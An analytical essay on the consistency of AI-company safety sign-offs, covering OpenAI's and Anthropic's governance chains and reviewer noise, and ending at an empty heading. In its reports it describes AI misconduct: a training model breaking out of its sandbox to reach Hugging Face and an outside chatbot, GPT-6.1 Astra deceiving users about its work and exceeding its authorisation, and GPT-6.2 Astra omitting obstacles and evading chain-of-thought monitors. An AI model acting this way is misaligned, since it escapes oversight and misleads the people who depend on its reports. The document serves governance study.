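# Consistency of safety sign-off decisions in frontier AI companies

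## How a frontier AI company decides to release or stop a model

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train models at or near the limit of current AI capabilities. Before one of these companies releases a new model to the public, someone inside it has to agree that the model is safe enough. Usually well before that, someone also has to agree that training may continue and that employees may use the model at work. Each such agreement is a *sign-off*, a formal decision by a person or body to let a model move to its next stage or keep running.

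Many of these companies have written down, in varying detail, who signs off and on what evidence. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted something similar. Sign-off decisions are frequent and involve different people, who see different evidence and have different views on how much risk is acceptable. One decision can therefore contradict another even when everyone has acted reasonably.

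### Four decisions and the people around them

Over the life of a model a company decides:

- whether to continue training it
- whether to let employees use it for practical work
- whether to release it to customers or the public
- whether to withdraw it once people are using it

A model that misbehaves during internal use can do damage before any customer has seen it. OpenAI employees can give a model at this stage wide access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

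Much depends on the *default*, which is what happens if nobody reaches a decision. Before a release, the default is usually to hold, so the model doesn't launch until someone signs off. Once a training run or public service is under way, the default is usually to continue, so someone has to make a *stop decision* to halt the run or withdraw the system. Refusing a release leaves things as they are, whereas stopping a run interrupts colleagues' work, often at great cost and often on evidence that is only half an hour old.

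Evidence comes from several teams. Capability evaluators measure what the model can do, including dangerous things. Safeguards engineers build and test defences, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. Security staff protect the model from theft and, increasingly, protect the outside world from it. Alignment researchers study whether the model does what its developers intend. Product managers know what customers want and when they want it, and lawyers know what the company has promised to regulators. These teams also change over time. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

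Outside organisations also supply evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or test AI models, deep access to OpenAI's models and internal systems. METR, for example, will assess alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. According to ITPro, the four will assess and report what they find, but the decision stays with OpenAI.

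Most of these people inform a decision that somebody else makes. An *advisory group* reviews evidence and makes recommendations but cannot bind anyone. The *final decision-maker* is the person or body whose decision stands even if the advisers disagree. A *veto* is the power of one person or team to prevent a change from the default. Companies use words like "oversight" and "review" for all of these, so it takes some care to work out which one they mean.

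### OpenAI's chain for a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI tracks them because they could lead to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each ability it has set *capability thresholds*, levels at which it must apply stronger safeguards. A model that reaches the High threshold must have adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches the Critical threshold must also have them during development, and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

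The process begins with automated tests, each with a pass mark that OpenAI sets beforehand. A model that scores beyond the mark may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the scores, along with anything that should affect their interpretation, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve experts trying to get dangerous help from the model or outsiders running a laboratory study.

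Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgment as well as test scores. OpenAI calls the finding a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy change log that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still wrote a report on the model's sabotage risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second policy from May 2026, reports that the company has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. Both responses are defensible, but they show that two companies, or two reviewers, could record opposite findings from equally unclear results.

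If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. In it they list the ways in which severe harm could come about, match each to the safeguards meant to prevent it, give the evidence that those safeguards work, and estimate the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied and that someone must accept or refuse. The SAG then has three options:

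1. It can find that the safeguards are sufficient and recommend deployment.
2. It can ask for more evaluation of the safeguards.
3. It can find the safeguards insufficient and recommend other deployment conditions, or more or better safeguards.

None of the options is simply "do not release". A member who thinks that nothing on offer would make the model safe has to use the third option and list what would have to change. OpenAI also wants the group's recommendations to be as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. That is an understandable request, but it shifts the discussion towards how to release the model and away from whether to release it.

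The recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", the framework's term for the chief executive or their designee. That person makes every final decision, including whether to deploy, and accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf.

The board sits above the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but the framework gives the board, not the committee, the power to reverse a decision or order a different course where necessary. The committee can delay a release until the company meets safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*, a Dutch news report on OpenAI's decision to make the committee an independent board committee.

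### The rules of the Safety Advisory Group

Three rules in an appendix to the framework determine how much influence the SAG has. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. Leadership also appoints a rotating chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs to make. Leadership can also make decisions without the SAG's participation. OpenAI writes that the SAG "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning it cannot block a decision by never finishing its discussion.

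The framework sets no size, quorum or voting rule for the group, and a majority of its members cannot decide whether a model is released. Suppose the group has seven members, and five want more tests while two, including the chair, want to recommend deployment. The chair decides for the group, so the group can still recommend deployment. If the chair sides with the five instead, the group asks for more tests, but the chief executive may release the model anyway. The chief executive may also release it if the group argues for a month without reaching a decision.

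The group still has some power, because OpenAI commits to documenting the reports the SAG receives, the group's decision and its reasoning. If the chief executive overrides the group, its objection remains on record, and the board can ask to see it. But the commitment covers the decision of the group as a whole, so if the chair overrules five colleagues, nobody is explicitly required to record how many disagreed.

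The membership of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) matters more because the group handles so much of the company's governance. In April 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had consolidated "all governance" under the SAG, which Sandhini Agarwal then chaired (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*).

### How current the chain is

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 15 April 2025. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The new text does not appear to be public yet. OpenAI still used the Preparedness Framework on 1 September, when it declared that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity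 (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European rules, but says the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The newer document counts a risk as systemic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. That is far below the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework, so two reviewers using different documents can be judging a model against different thresholds. A second board, the directors of OpenAI Ireland, also oversees these risks for European purposes.

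The newer document is vague about the earlier stages. If the residual risk is acceptable, a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but the sentence doesn't name an approver. For deployment, OpenAI refers the reader back to the appendix with the SAG's rules.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and what reviewers look for changes between stages. During training, when nobody can be sure how the model will behave, OpenAI relies on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments that limit what the model can reach. As the model gets wider access, more depends on its own alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. The company's determinations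 "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the board's committee, so an internal sign-off might not go through the SAG. The 2025 framework uses stronger wording for deployments, where every SAG recommendation goes to leadership.

### Who can stop a run

A company's top leaders decide whether to release a model, but teams much lower in the company can stop a training run. Under rules that OpenAI described in August 2026, software monitors the model's activity and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators. Likely breaches of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For these alarms, OpenAI has reversed the usual default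 of continuing while there is doubt.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system caught it and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued until staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. The automatic stop had failed, and OpenAI admitted that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The reviewer had the evidence in time, but people seem to have thought that the run might be meant to continue because it was still going. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, IT之家 reports.

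OpenAI has since built a central system called Control Room. Each time a research job needs output from a model, the software running the model first checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. When a person or monitoring system orders a stop, the job can get no more output after at most 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses every request, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). Any research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved *safety case*, a written argument with evidence that the activity is safe enough. This approval is another sign-off, well below the level of the chief executive, and Raj does not report who gives it. The safety case guidelines OpenAI published in September cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, a limit the company pointed out, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI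 plans to make training AI models safer*.

Withdrawal of a released model gets the least attention. Raj notes that OpenAI has the technical means to take a public model down. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to check any evidence that a released model's safeguards are failing and to review those safeguards, but it does not promise to suspend the model in the meantime.

### Anthropic's chain, and the others

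As of July 2026, the latest version of the Responsible Scaling Policy on Anthropic's page is 3.3, in effect since 26 May. Anthropic's chain centres on the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months, whereas OpenAI's follows one deployment at a time. The report covers all public models, and internal models that Anthropic thinks could add significant risk beyond that of the public ones. In it, the company assesses the overall risk and explains why it is going ahead with development and deployment. Version 3.3 refined the rules for updates on single models between reports.

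Who has to approve a Risk Report depends on the argument in it. Sometimes a company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its model adds little *marginal risk* because other developers' models already create much of the danger. If Anthropic's decision rests even partly on such an argument, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report, Williams and Freund explain. (The Trust is separate from the ordinary shareholders and chooses some of Anthropic's directors.) The extra check makes sense because "others are doing it anyway" is an easy argument for a company in a race to believe. However, two reports on the same model, with the same evidence, could need different approvals if one relied on marginal risk and the other called the risk low outright.

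Williams and Freund do not say who approves an ordinary Risk Report. They suggest that Anthropic could have promised board sign-off before deploying models above a certain capability level, which implies that the policy contained no such general promise. A Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, and an outside party checks every year whether the company has followed its main procedures. According to Anthropic, since version 3.2 the Trust can also request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The company's only statement about stopping is that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit.

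Google DeepMind and Meta have published similar policies, and the companies borrow from one another. OpenAI, for example, credits Meta's framework for some of its criteria and Anthropic's for the idea of the two reports. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what such policies tend to share, including conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight, but also notes that each policy is unique. Policies that share a commitment to "accountability" can still differ on whether a council, an executive or a board makes the final decision, which is what matters for consistency. OpenAI and Anthropic compare as follows.

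| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance; outside reviewers in some cases |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Board and Trust must both approve if the case rests partly on marginal risk; Williams and Freund name no approver otherwise |
| Who can reverse | Board; its safety committee can review and delay | No power to reverse in Williams and Freund's account; the Trust can request outside review |
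| Who can stop | Safety, security and research teams for a training run; board by reversing a decision | The company "remains free" to pause; no named team |

### What outsiders cannot see

In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each category and its reasons for deploying for each major deployment, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation. People outside the company are not told how many people were for or against a decision, and they do not receive dissenting opinions. Because the promise to publish covers only deployments, OpenAI does not have to report on a model it decides to hold back.

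Most refusals therefore leave no public trace. One exception is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI cancelled in September 2026. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Neither fault belongs to the three abilities for which the Preparedness Framework sets thresholds. Sam Altman, the chief executive, treated the cancellation as a normal product decision about a model that would not have been good for users. It is unclear from these remarks whether the SAG recommended against release, whether the matter ever reached it, or whether anyone at OpenAI argued for shipping the model.

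## What it means for sign-off decisions to be consistent

"Consistent" has at least four senses, and a company's sign-off decisions can meet one while failing another. For example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and cancelled its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, later that month. One observer might call those decisions inconsistent, while another might say they differed because the models differed, and both could be right.

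### Four senses of the word

*Agreement between reviewers* means that the same case gets the same answer whoever reviews it. Suppose a company gives the same test results to two qualified reviewers who don't talk to each other. If one would sign off on the model and the other would hold it, the outcome depends on which reviewer gets the case.

*Like treatment over time* means that similar cases get similar decisions. Suppose a company holds back a model in March because its filter lets through 4% of requests for help with weapons, then in June releases a similar model whose filter also lets through 4%. It is hard to judge whether these decisions are consistent, because no two models are alike and anyone defending the June decision can find some difference. That difference has to affect the risk, and it is much more convincing if the company identified it as relevant before seeing the June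 results.

*Fit between linked answers* means that the answers to connected questions do not contradict each other. A company's answers do not fit if, for example, it finds that a model has crossed a capability threshold, has a rule that such models need extra safeguards, and releases the model without them. This can happen even if each step looked fine to whoever took it.

*Independence from order and framing* means that the order and wording of the questions don't change the decision. For example, when the evidence is thin, a reviewer may well answer "no" to both "Is there a reason to delay this launch?" and "Is there enough evidence to launch?" The launch would go ahead if the reviewer were asked the first question and be held if they were asked the second.

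At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision alone, so there is no second decision-maker at that step to disagree. Decisions can still be inconsistent, because the same person can decide similar cases differently in March and June, and the chief executive might decide a case differently than a delegate would have.

### Correctness, unanimity and changes of mind

Reviewers can be consistent in all four senses and still approve dangerous models, for example by approving all ten models they review when three are dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, applies the statistical distinction between bias and variance to AI models, and it applies to reviewers too. Bias is systematic error in one direction, and variance is unpredictable variation. Making reviewers more consistent reduces variance but not bias.

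Sign-off decisions can be consistent without being unanimous. A panel that approves a model by five votes to two can be consistent if it approves similar models by similar margins. A unanimous vote may only show that the other reviewers went along with the chair, who spoke first, so a company has to ask reviewers separately to find out whether they agree.

A company can also change its mind on new evidence and still be consistent. In August, OpenAI thought Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and on 1 September it concluded that the model had. OpenAI attributed the change to more evidence and additional evaluations. The change was consistent if the August reviewers would have reached the September conclusion had they seen the September results. If new results only ever turn holds into releases over several models, something besides the evidence is probably affecting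 the decisions.

### Why inconsistency is costly

A consistent process can be consistently wrong, so it takes an argument to show that consistency is worth having. The argument has five premises:

1. Some reviewers, or some routes to a sign-off, are more lenient than others on the same case.
2. Teams that want a sign-off have some influence over who reviews their case, when it comes up or how it is described.
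3. Teams learn which choices work and use them.
4. Outsiders rely on a company's published commitments to predict what it will do.
5. A safeguard protects people only where the company actually applies it.

If the first three premises hold, the company's real standard drifts towards that of its most lenient reviewer. Suppose each of three reviewers would wrongly approve a dangerous model one time in five. A team that is assigned one reviewer has a 20% chance of getting such a model approved. If the team can try all three, and they make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. In practice reviewers share some blind spots, so the increase would be smaller. This can happen without any dishonesty, because a team with a deadline will naturally prefer a reviewer who seems to understand its product.

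The second premise is the least certain at OpenAI. Leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group, so a product team can't choose its members, but the team may be able to choose when to submit a model and how to describe it. There seems to be no public evidence that a team there has sought out a lenient reviewer.

The fourth premise matters most to competitors and regulators. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have called for common standards so that developers who put safety first don't lose out. For that to work, each company has to believe it can predict what the others will do from their written rules. If a company holds back one model under a rule and releases a similar one under the same rule, others can't use the rule to predict its next decision with much confidence.

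Safeguards are expensive enough for the fifth premise to matter. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing a job needs, according to Constantin, and the company now requires it for reinforcement learning on its more capable models. OpenAI had no such monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. A company that monitors nine of ten training runs spends nine-tenths of what monitoring them all would cost, and the run it skips may be the one that goes wrong. Altman and Brockman also acknowledged that OpenAI's pause in September hurt it competitively, and that pause will have achieved less if the company carries on next time in the same circumstances.

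On a single decision, an erratic but often cautious process is better than a reliably permissive one. If ten dangerous models come up for review, reviewers who approve everything release all ten, while reviewers who block each with a 60% chance release about four. The erratic reviewers are clearly preferable if a release can't be undone and nobody gets a second attempt at approval.

But teams usually do get a second attempt. If each review independently has a 40% chance of approving a dangerous model, a team that can resubmit it unchanged has about a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of getting it approved within three attempts. Erratic reviewers also block safe models, and staff who have seen that happen will tend to treat a refusal as bad luck and try again. The objection also leaves out a third option, a process that is reliably cautious. It is still a useful warning, because a company that makes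 a permissive process more consistent without raising its standard may remove the occasional refusals that were keeping people safe.

### OpenAI's decisions from August to November 2026

OpenAI made a series of decisions about closely related models within four months, which makes them a good test of these definitions:

- In August, OpenAI paused work on Astra because it might meet the Critical threshold, as Constantin reported. The Next Web (2026) also attributes a delay to the model's release to its cyber capability.
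- On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, the model could discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction.
- On 3 September, OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. It went first to business customers in an access programme called Daybreak, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. Altman called it the company's "most aligned model ever".
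- On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. It had planned to launch the model in October, writes Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.
- On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra's release because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

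OpenAI released a model that it had just placed in its most dangerous category for hacking, then withheld the next one over how it behaved towards users. These decisions can be consistent because they dealt with different problems. A company can limit hacking help by filtering requests and vetting customers. Those measures do much less to stop a model from overstepping its instructions while working for an honest customer. Mediafax notes that OpenAI had designed GPT-6.1 Astra to handle more complex tasks with less human involvement, which would let such a fault do more damage.

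Both decisions could come from a single rule that a model can be released if safeguards cover its dangerous abilities and it behaves no worse than the model it replaces. On OpenAI's evidence, GPT-6 Astra passes because it was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. GPT-6.1 Astra fails because it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced this rule, but it is probably the simplest one that fits both decisions.

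The release of GPT-6.2 Astra fits less well. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. If GPT-6.2 Astra had to behave no worse than GPT-6 Astra in every respect, it should have failed too.

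GPT-6.1 Astra also had a mixed record. Saachi Jain said it had improved in some ways, including being less inclined to avoid tasks, Mediafax reports. So OpenAI weighed gains against losses in both cases and reached opposite answers. It may have been right to. Leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than what GPT-6.1 Astra did, and by November OpenAI had expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour. To call the decisions consistent, an outsider would need to know:

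- how GPT-6.1 Astra scored on the same tests as the models before and after it, especially on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work honestly
- what score OpenAI required, and whether it chose that score before seeing the results
- how much improvement on one test could make up for a decline on another
- what OpenAI changed between GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra
- who recommended each decision and who made it

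In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release", so the promise doesn't cover the first item. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section called "Blocker Deception", so outsiders can at least examine what seems to be the reporting fault in the released model. OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases in training, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on the day it confirmed the cancellation. Similar documents for release decisions, including refusals, would answer much of the list.

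OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical raises a separate problem for consistency. Not For Private Gain (2026), a project tracking OpenAI's restructuring and run by staff of two advocacy groups, points out that OpenAI had intended to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached a Critical level. OpenAI then declared Astra Critical with the old text still in place. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards as it needed them instead of taking them from an existing standard. The safeguards may have been good, but without an earlier standard, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it would have accepted the same ones for a different model.

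How a company labels a decision could also affect consistency. When OpenAI restructured, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors would consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI hasn't publicly explained which decisions fall into that category. Altman described the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as a product decision. If that label determines what the directors may consider, the same test results could lead to a release under one label and a hold under the other. There is no sign that the label changed the outcome for GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back.

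### Kolter's testimony about earlier delays

OpenAI had delayed models for safety reasons before Astra. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, testified about earlier delays in the Musk v. Altman trial (transcript dated 12 May 2026). He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information or data before a final review had ended up delaying a model on many other occasions. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

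The testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than read reports. Under the restructuring agreements, the committee can also require safety measures, up to halting a release. These powers go beyond those in the older Preparedness Framework. But we can learn little about consistency from the testimony, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models the committee delayed or why. The two formal requests could reflect a steady standard that only two models failed, or arbitrary interventions in two of many similar cases. The informal delays are even harder to assess, since a request for more data can hold up a release without anyone having to decide that the model is unsafe.

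### Are smarter organisations less coherent?

A small survey that Sohl-Dickstein published in 2023 suggests that a company full of very capable people won't necessarily make consistent decisions. He was interested in whether more intelligent AI would pursue its goals more coherently, but he included human organisations in the comparison.

Fourteen people took part, all of whom had or were studying for a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entries in all. Five people, one of whom had also made a list, then ranked all 60 by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, meaning roughly how well an entity's behaviour fits a single, self-consistent set of goals. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the participants his hypothesis. He shuffled the starting order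 of the entries for each person ranking them, then averaged the rankings.

When one group considered an organisation more intelligent, the other group tended to rank it lower for coherence. The same was true of living creatures and machine-learning models.

Sohl-Dickstein's survey is weak evidence about sign-off decisions. Participants ranked organisations by impression, and nobody checked how those organisations had made decisions. The participants were also few, had similar backgrounds and knew Sohl-Dickstein personally. They agreed fairly well about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, which suggests that they interpreted the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein calls the results "suggestive rather than definitive" and raises the possibility that intelligent entities only look incoherent because observers can't follow their plans.

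Size may also explain some of the result for organisations. People may tend to think of large institutions as intelligent, and large institutions also have more departments and competing aims. A company that sells software, does research and lobbies governments could rank low on pursuing a single goal even if its safety reviewers treated every model alike.

Sohl-Dickstein suggests that internal rules might let an organisation pursue a goal more coherently than any of its members could alone. He proposes measuring an organisation's incoherence by the share of its staff, money or time that goes to activities unconnected to its mission. A more direct test for sign-offs is to give several reviewers the same file separately and compare their decisions.

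## Different reviewers, same evidence

When qualified people judge the same file separately, some of them usually disagree. In their 2021 book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the term "noise" for unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, either by different reviewers or by one reviewer on different occasions. A company may want a biologist and a security engineer to raise different concerns about a model, but it doesn't want the verdict to depend on which of them reviewed it.

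### The parts of noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise by where it comes from:

- *Level noise* arises because some reviewers are stricter than others on every case.
- *Pattern noise* arises because reviewers weigh the features of a case differently, so a model that alarms one reviewer may not bother another.
- *Occasion noise* is variation within one person, who might judge a file more harshly just after reading about an accident. The book treats it as the unstable part of pattern noise.

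In this invented example, three reviewers score four models for residual risk from 0 to 10, and the company holds back any model that scores 6 or more.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Reviewer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 4 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Cleo | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Model's average | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

All three would release Model A and hold Model D. Only Ada would hold B, and only Cleo would release C.

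Ada's average is one point above the overall average of 5, Ben's equals it, and Cleo's is one point below. The variance due to level noise is the average of the squares of these differences (1, 0 and −1), which is about 0.67.

If the reviewers differed only in strictness, Ada would score every model one point above its average. She would give Model B a 5, but she gave it a 7, a difference of two points. Squaring this difference for each of the twelve scores and averaging the results gives 1.5, the variance due to pattern noise. Adding the variance due to strictness brings the total to about 2.17, of which roughly 70% is pattern noise.

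The company could correct for strictness by taking a point off Ada's scores and adding one to Cleo's, but the reviewers would still be split on Models B and C. Ada's score for Model B would be 6, and she would still be the only one who wants to hold it. On Model C, Ada and Cleo would both be at 5, and only Ben would want to hold it.

Measuring occasion noise requires the same reviewers to score the same files again. Suppose they rescore them a month later, without looking at their first scores, and every score moves by one point. Half the average squared change, 0.5, estimates the variance due to the occasion, so about a third of the 1.5 variance would come from the occasion and the rest from the reviewers' lasting views. With twelve scores this is only a rough estimate, because some of the day-to-day variation also ends up in the reviewers' averages.

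### Two experiments at a machine-learning conference

Some of the best measurements of duplicated review come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that 166 papers completed the process and that the committees disagreed on 43 of them, or 26%. This was close to what the chairs had predicted. Many researchers were upset by another way of counting the same results, which showed that each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

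Cortes and Lawrence also split the variance in about 6,000 reviewer scores, attributing 1.28 to the paper, 0.24 to the reviewer's general generosity, and 1.27 to the reviewer's opinion of that particular paper. The 0.24 corresponds roughly to level noise. The 1.27 would be pattern and occasion noise together, which the data can't separate because nobody reviewed the same paper twice. On that reading, level noise was only about a sixth of the noise. The chairs had already adjusted the scores for generosity during the conference, and the committees still disagreed on a quarter of the papers.

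The conference had grown more than fivefold by the time its 2021 chairs repeated the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how they sent a random 10% of submissions to two committees without telling either one. The committees reached opposite verdicts on 203 of 882 papers (23%). Had they accepted papers at random, at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%. The disagreement rate rises to about 27% without the 118 papers that were withdrawn after their authors saw the first reviews. As in the earlier experiment, about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had rerun the process, so growth doesn't seem to have made the reviews noisier.

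After the decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed committee leaders what the other committee had written and asked for their reactions. In 48% of the answers, the leaders said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, they stood by their original decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. A third reviewer might not help much with a borderline case, but could well catch a mistake that two others overlooked.

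The two committees reached unanimous but opposite verdicts on 24 papers. Anyone who saw only one committee's verdicts on those papers would have thought the decisions were clear.

Reviewers could also flag a paper for ethics review, which is probably the closest thing in the experiment to a safety decision. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one paper on average, so the flags weren't random, but whether a paper was flagged still depended mostly on who reviewed it.

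### Twelve ethics committees

Ethics committees resemble release panels more closely, because they decide whether work that might harm people can go ahead. In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) submitted an identical protocol to twelve UK committees. The trial would compare stopping milk feeds with continuing them, both common practices, in premature babies who need a blood transfusion. Committee members didn't know that other committees had the same application.

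Nine committees approved the trial and three rejected it. All three objected to the consent process, in which babies would be enrolled unless their parents opted out. The other nine accepted it, although some had questioned it at first.

This looks like pattern noise, since the three committees treated one feature as disqualifying and the others could accept it. But one protocol is not enough to rule out that these three are strict about everything. The sample may also be atypical, because only 27 of the 88 invited committees agreed to take part.

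Dialogue with the researchers probably reduced the disagreement. Eleven committees asked for written replies before deciding, and Gale and colleagues standardised those replies so that every committee had the same information. Ten committees questioned a sentence suggesting that babies outside the trial might face more risk than those in it, but no committee rejected the trial because of it. The dispute over consent remained because the researchers wouldn't give up the opt-out process, which three committees refused to accept.

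### How much of this applies to AI models

The 23% figure shouldn't be applied to model releases. Conference reviewers are unpaid, judge partly on novelty and can accept only a limited number of papers. A release panel has set thresholds, paid staff and usually more time for each case. Two panels inside one company would also read the same Capabilities Report and may have discussed the model for weeks, so they would probably agree more often than two NeurIPS committees. Some of that agreement would be worth little, because if the report leaves out a failed test, both panels will miss it.

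Discussion within a panel doesn't make that panel interchangeable with another, and this finding does carry over. NeurIPS reviewers discussed each paper before recommending a verdict, and the ethics committees also deliberated. A company with one advisory group can't observe this kind of disagreement because it never sees what a second group would have said.

A company also reviews too few models to learn much from its own record. If it sent ten models to two panels that disagree on 23% of cases in the long run, there would still be about a 7% chance (0.77¹⁰) that the panels agreed on all ten. The company might then conclude that it had no problem.

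Holds are likely to be less reliable than releases if they are rarer. At NeurIPS, where most papers were rejected, a second committee would have accepted only 15% of the rejected papers but rejected half of the accepted ones. In a company that releases most of its models, holds are the rarer verdict. Suppose two panels each review 100 models, hold ten and agree on 90 of the 100 verdicts. They would have only five holds in common, and each would release five models that the other held. A 90% rate of agreement isn't good enough if the ten models they disagree on include the dangerous ones.

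Cortes and Lawrence found that, after seven years, reviewers' scores didn't predict how often accepted papers had been cited, but rejected papers with lower scores did tend to have fewer citations. Reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than at picking the best ones. This is somewhat reassuring, because a release panel mainly needs to recognise bad cases. But low citations are a poor stand-in for danger, and an impressive model can still be unsafe.

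### Anthropic's staff surveys

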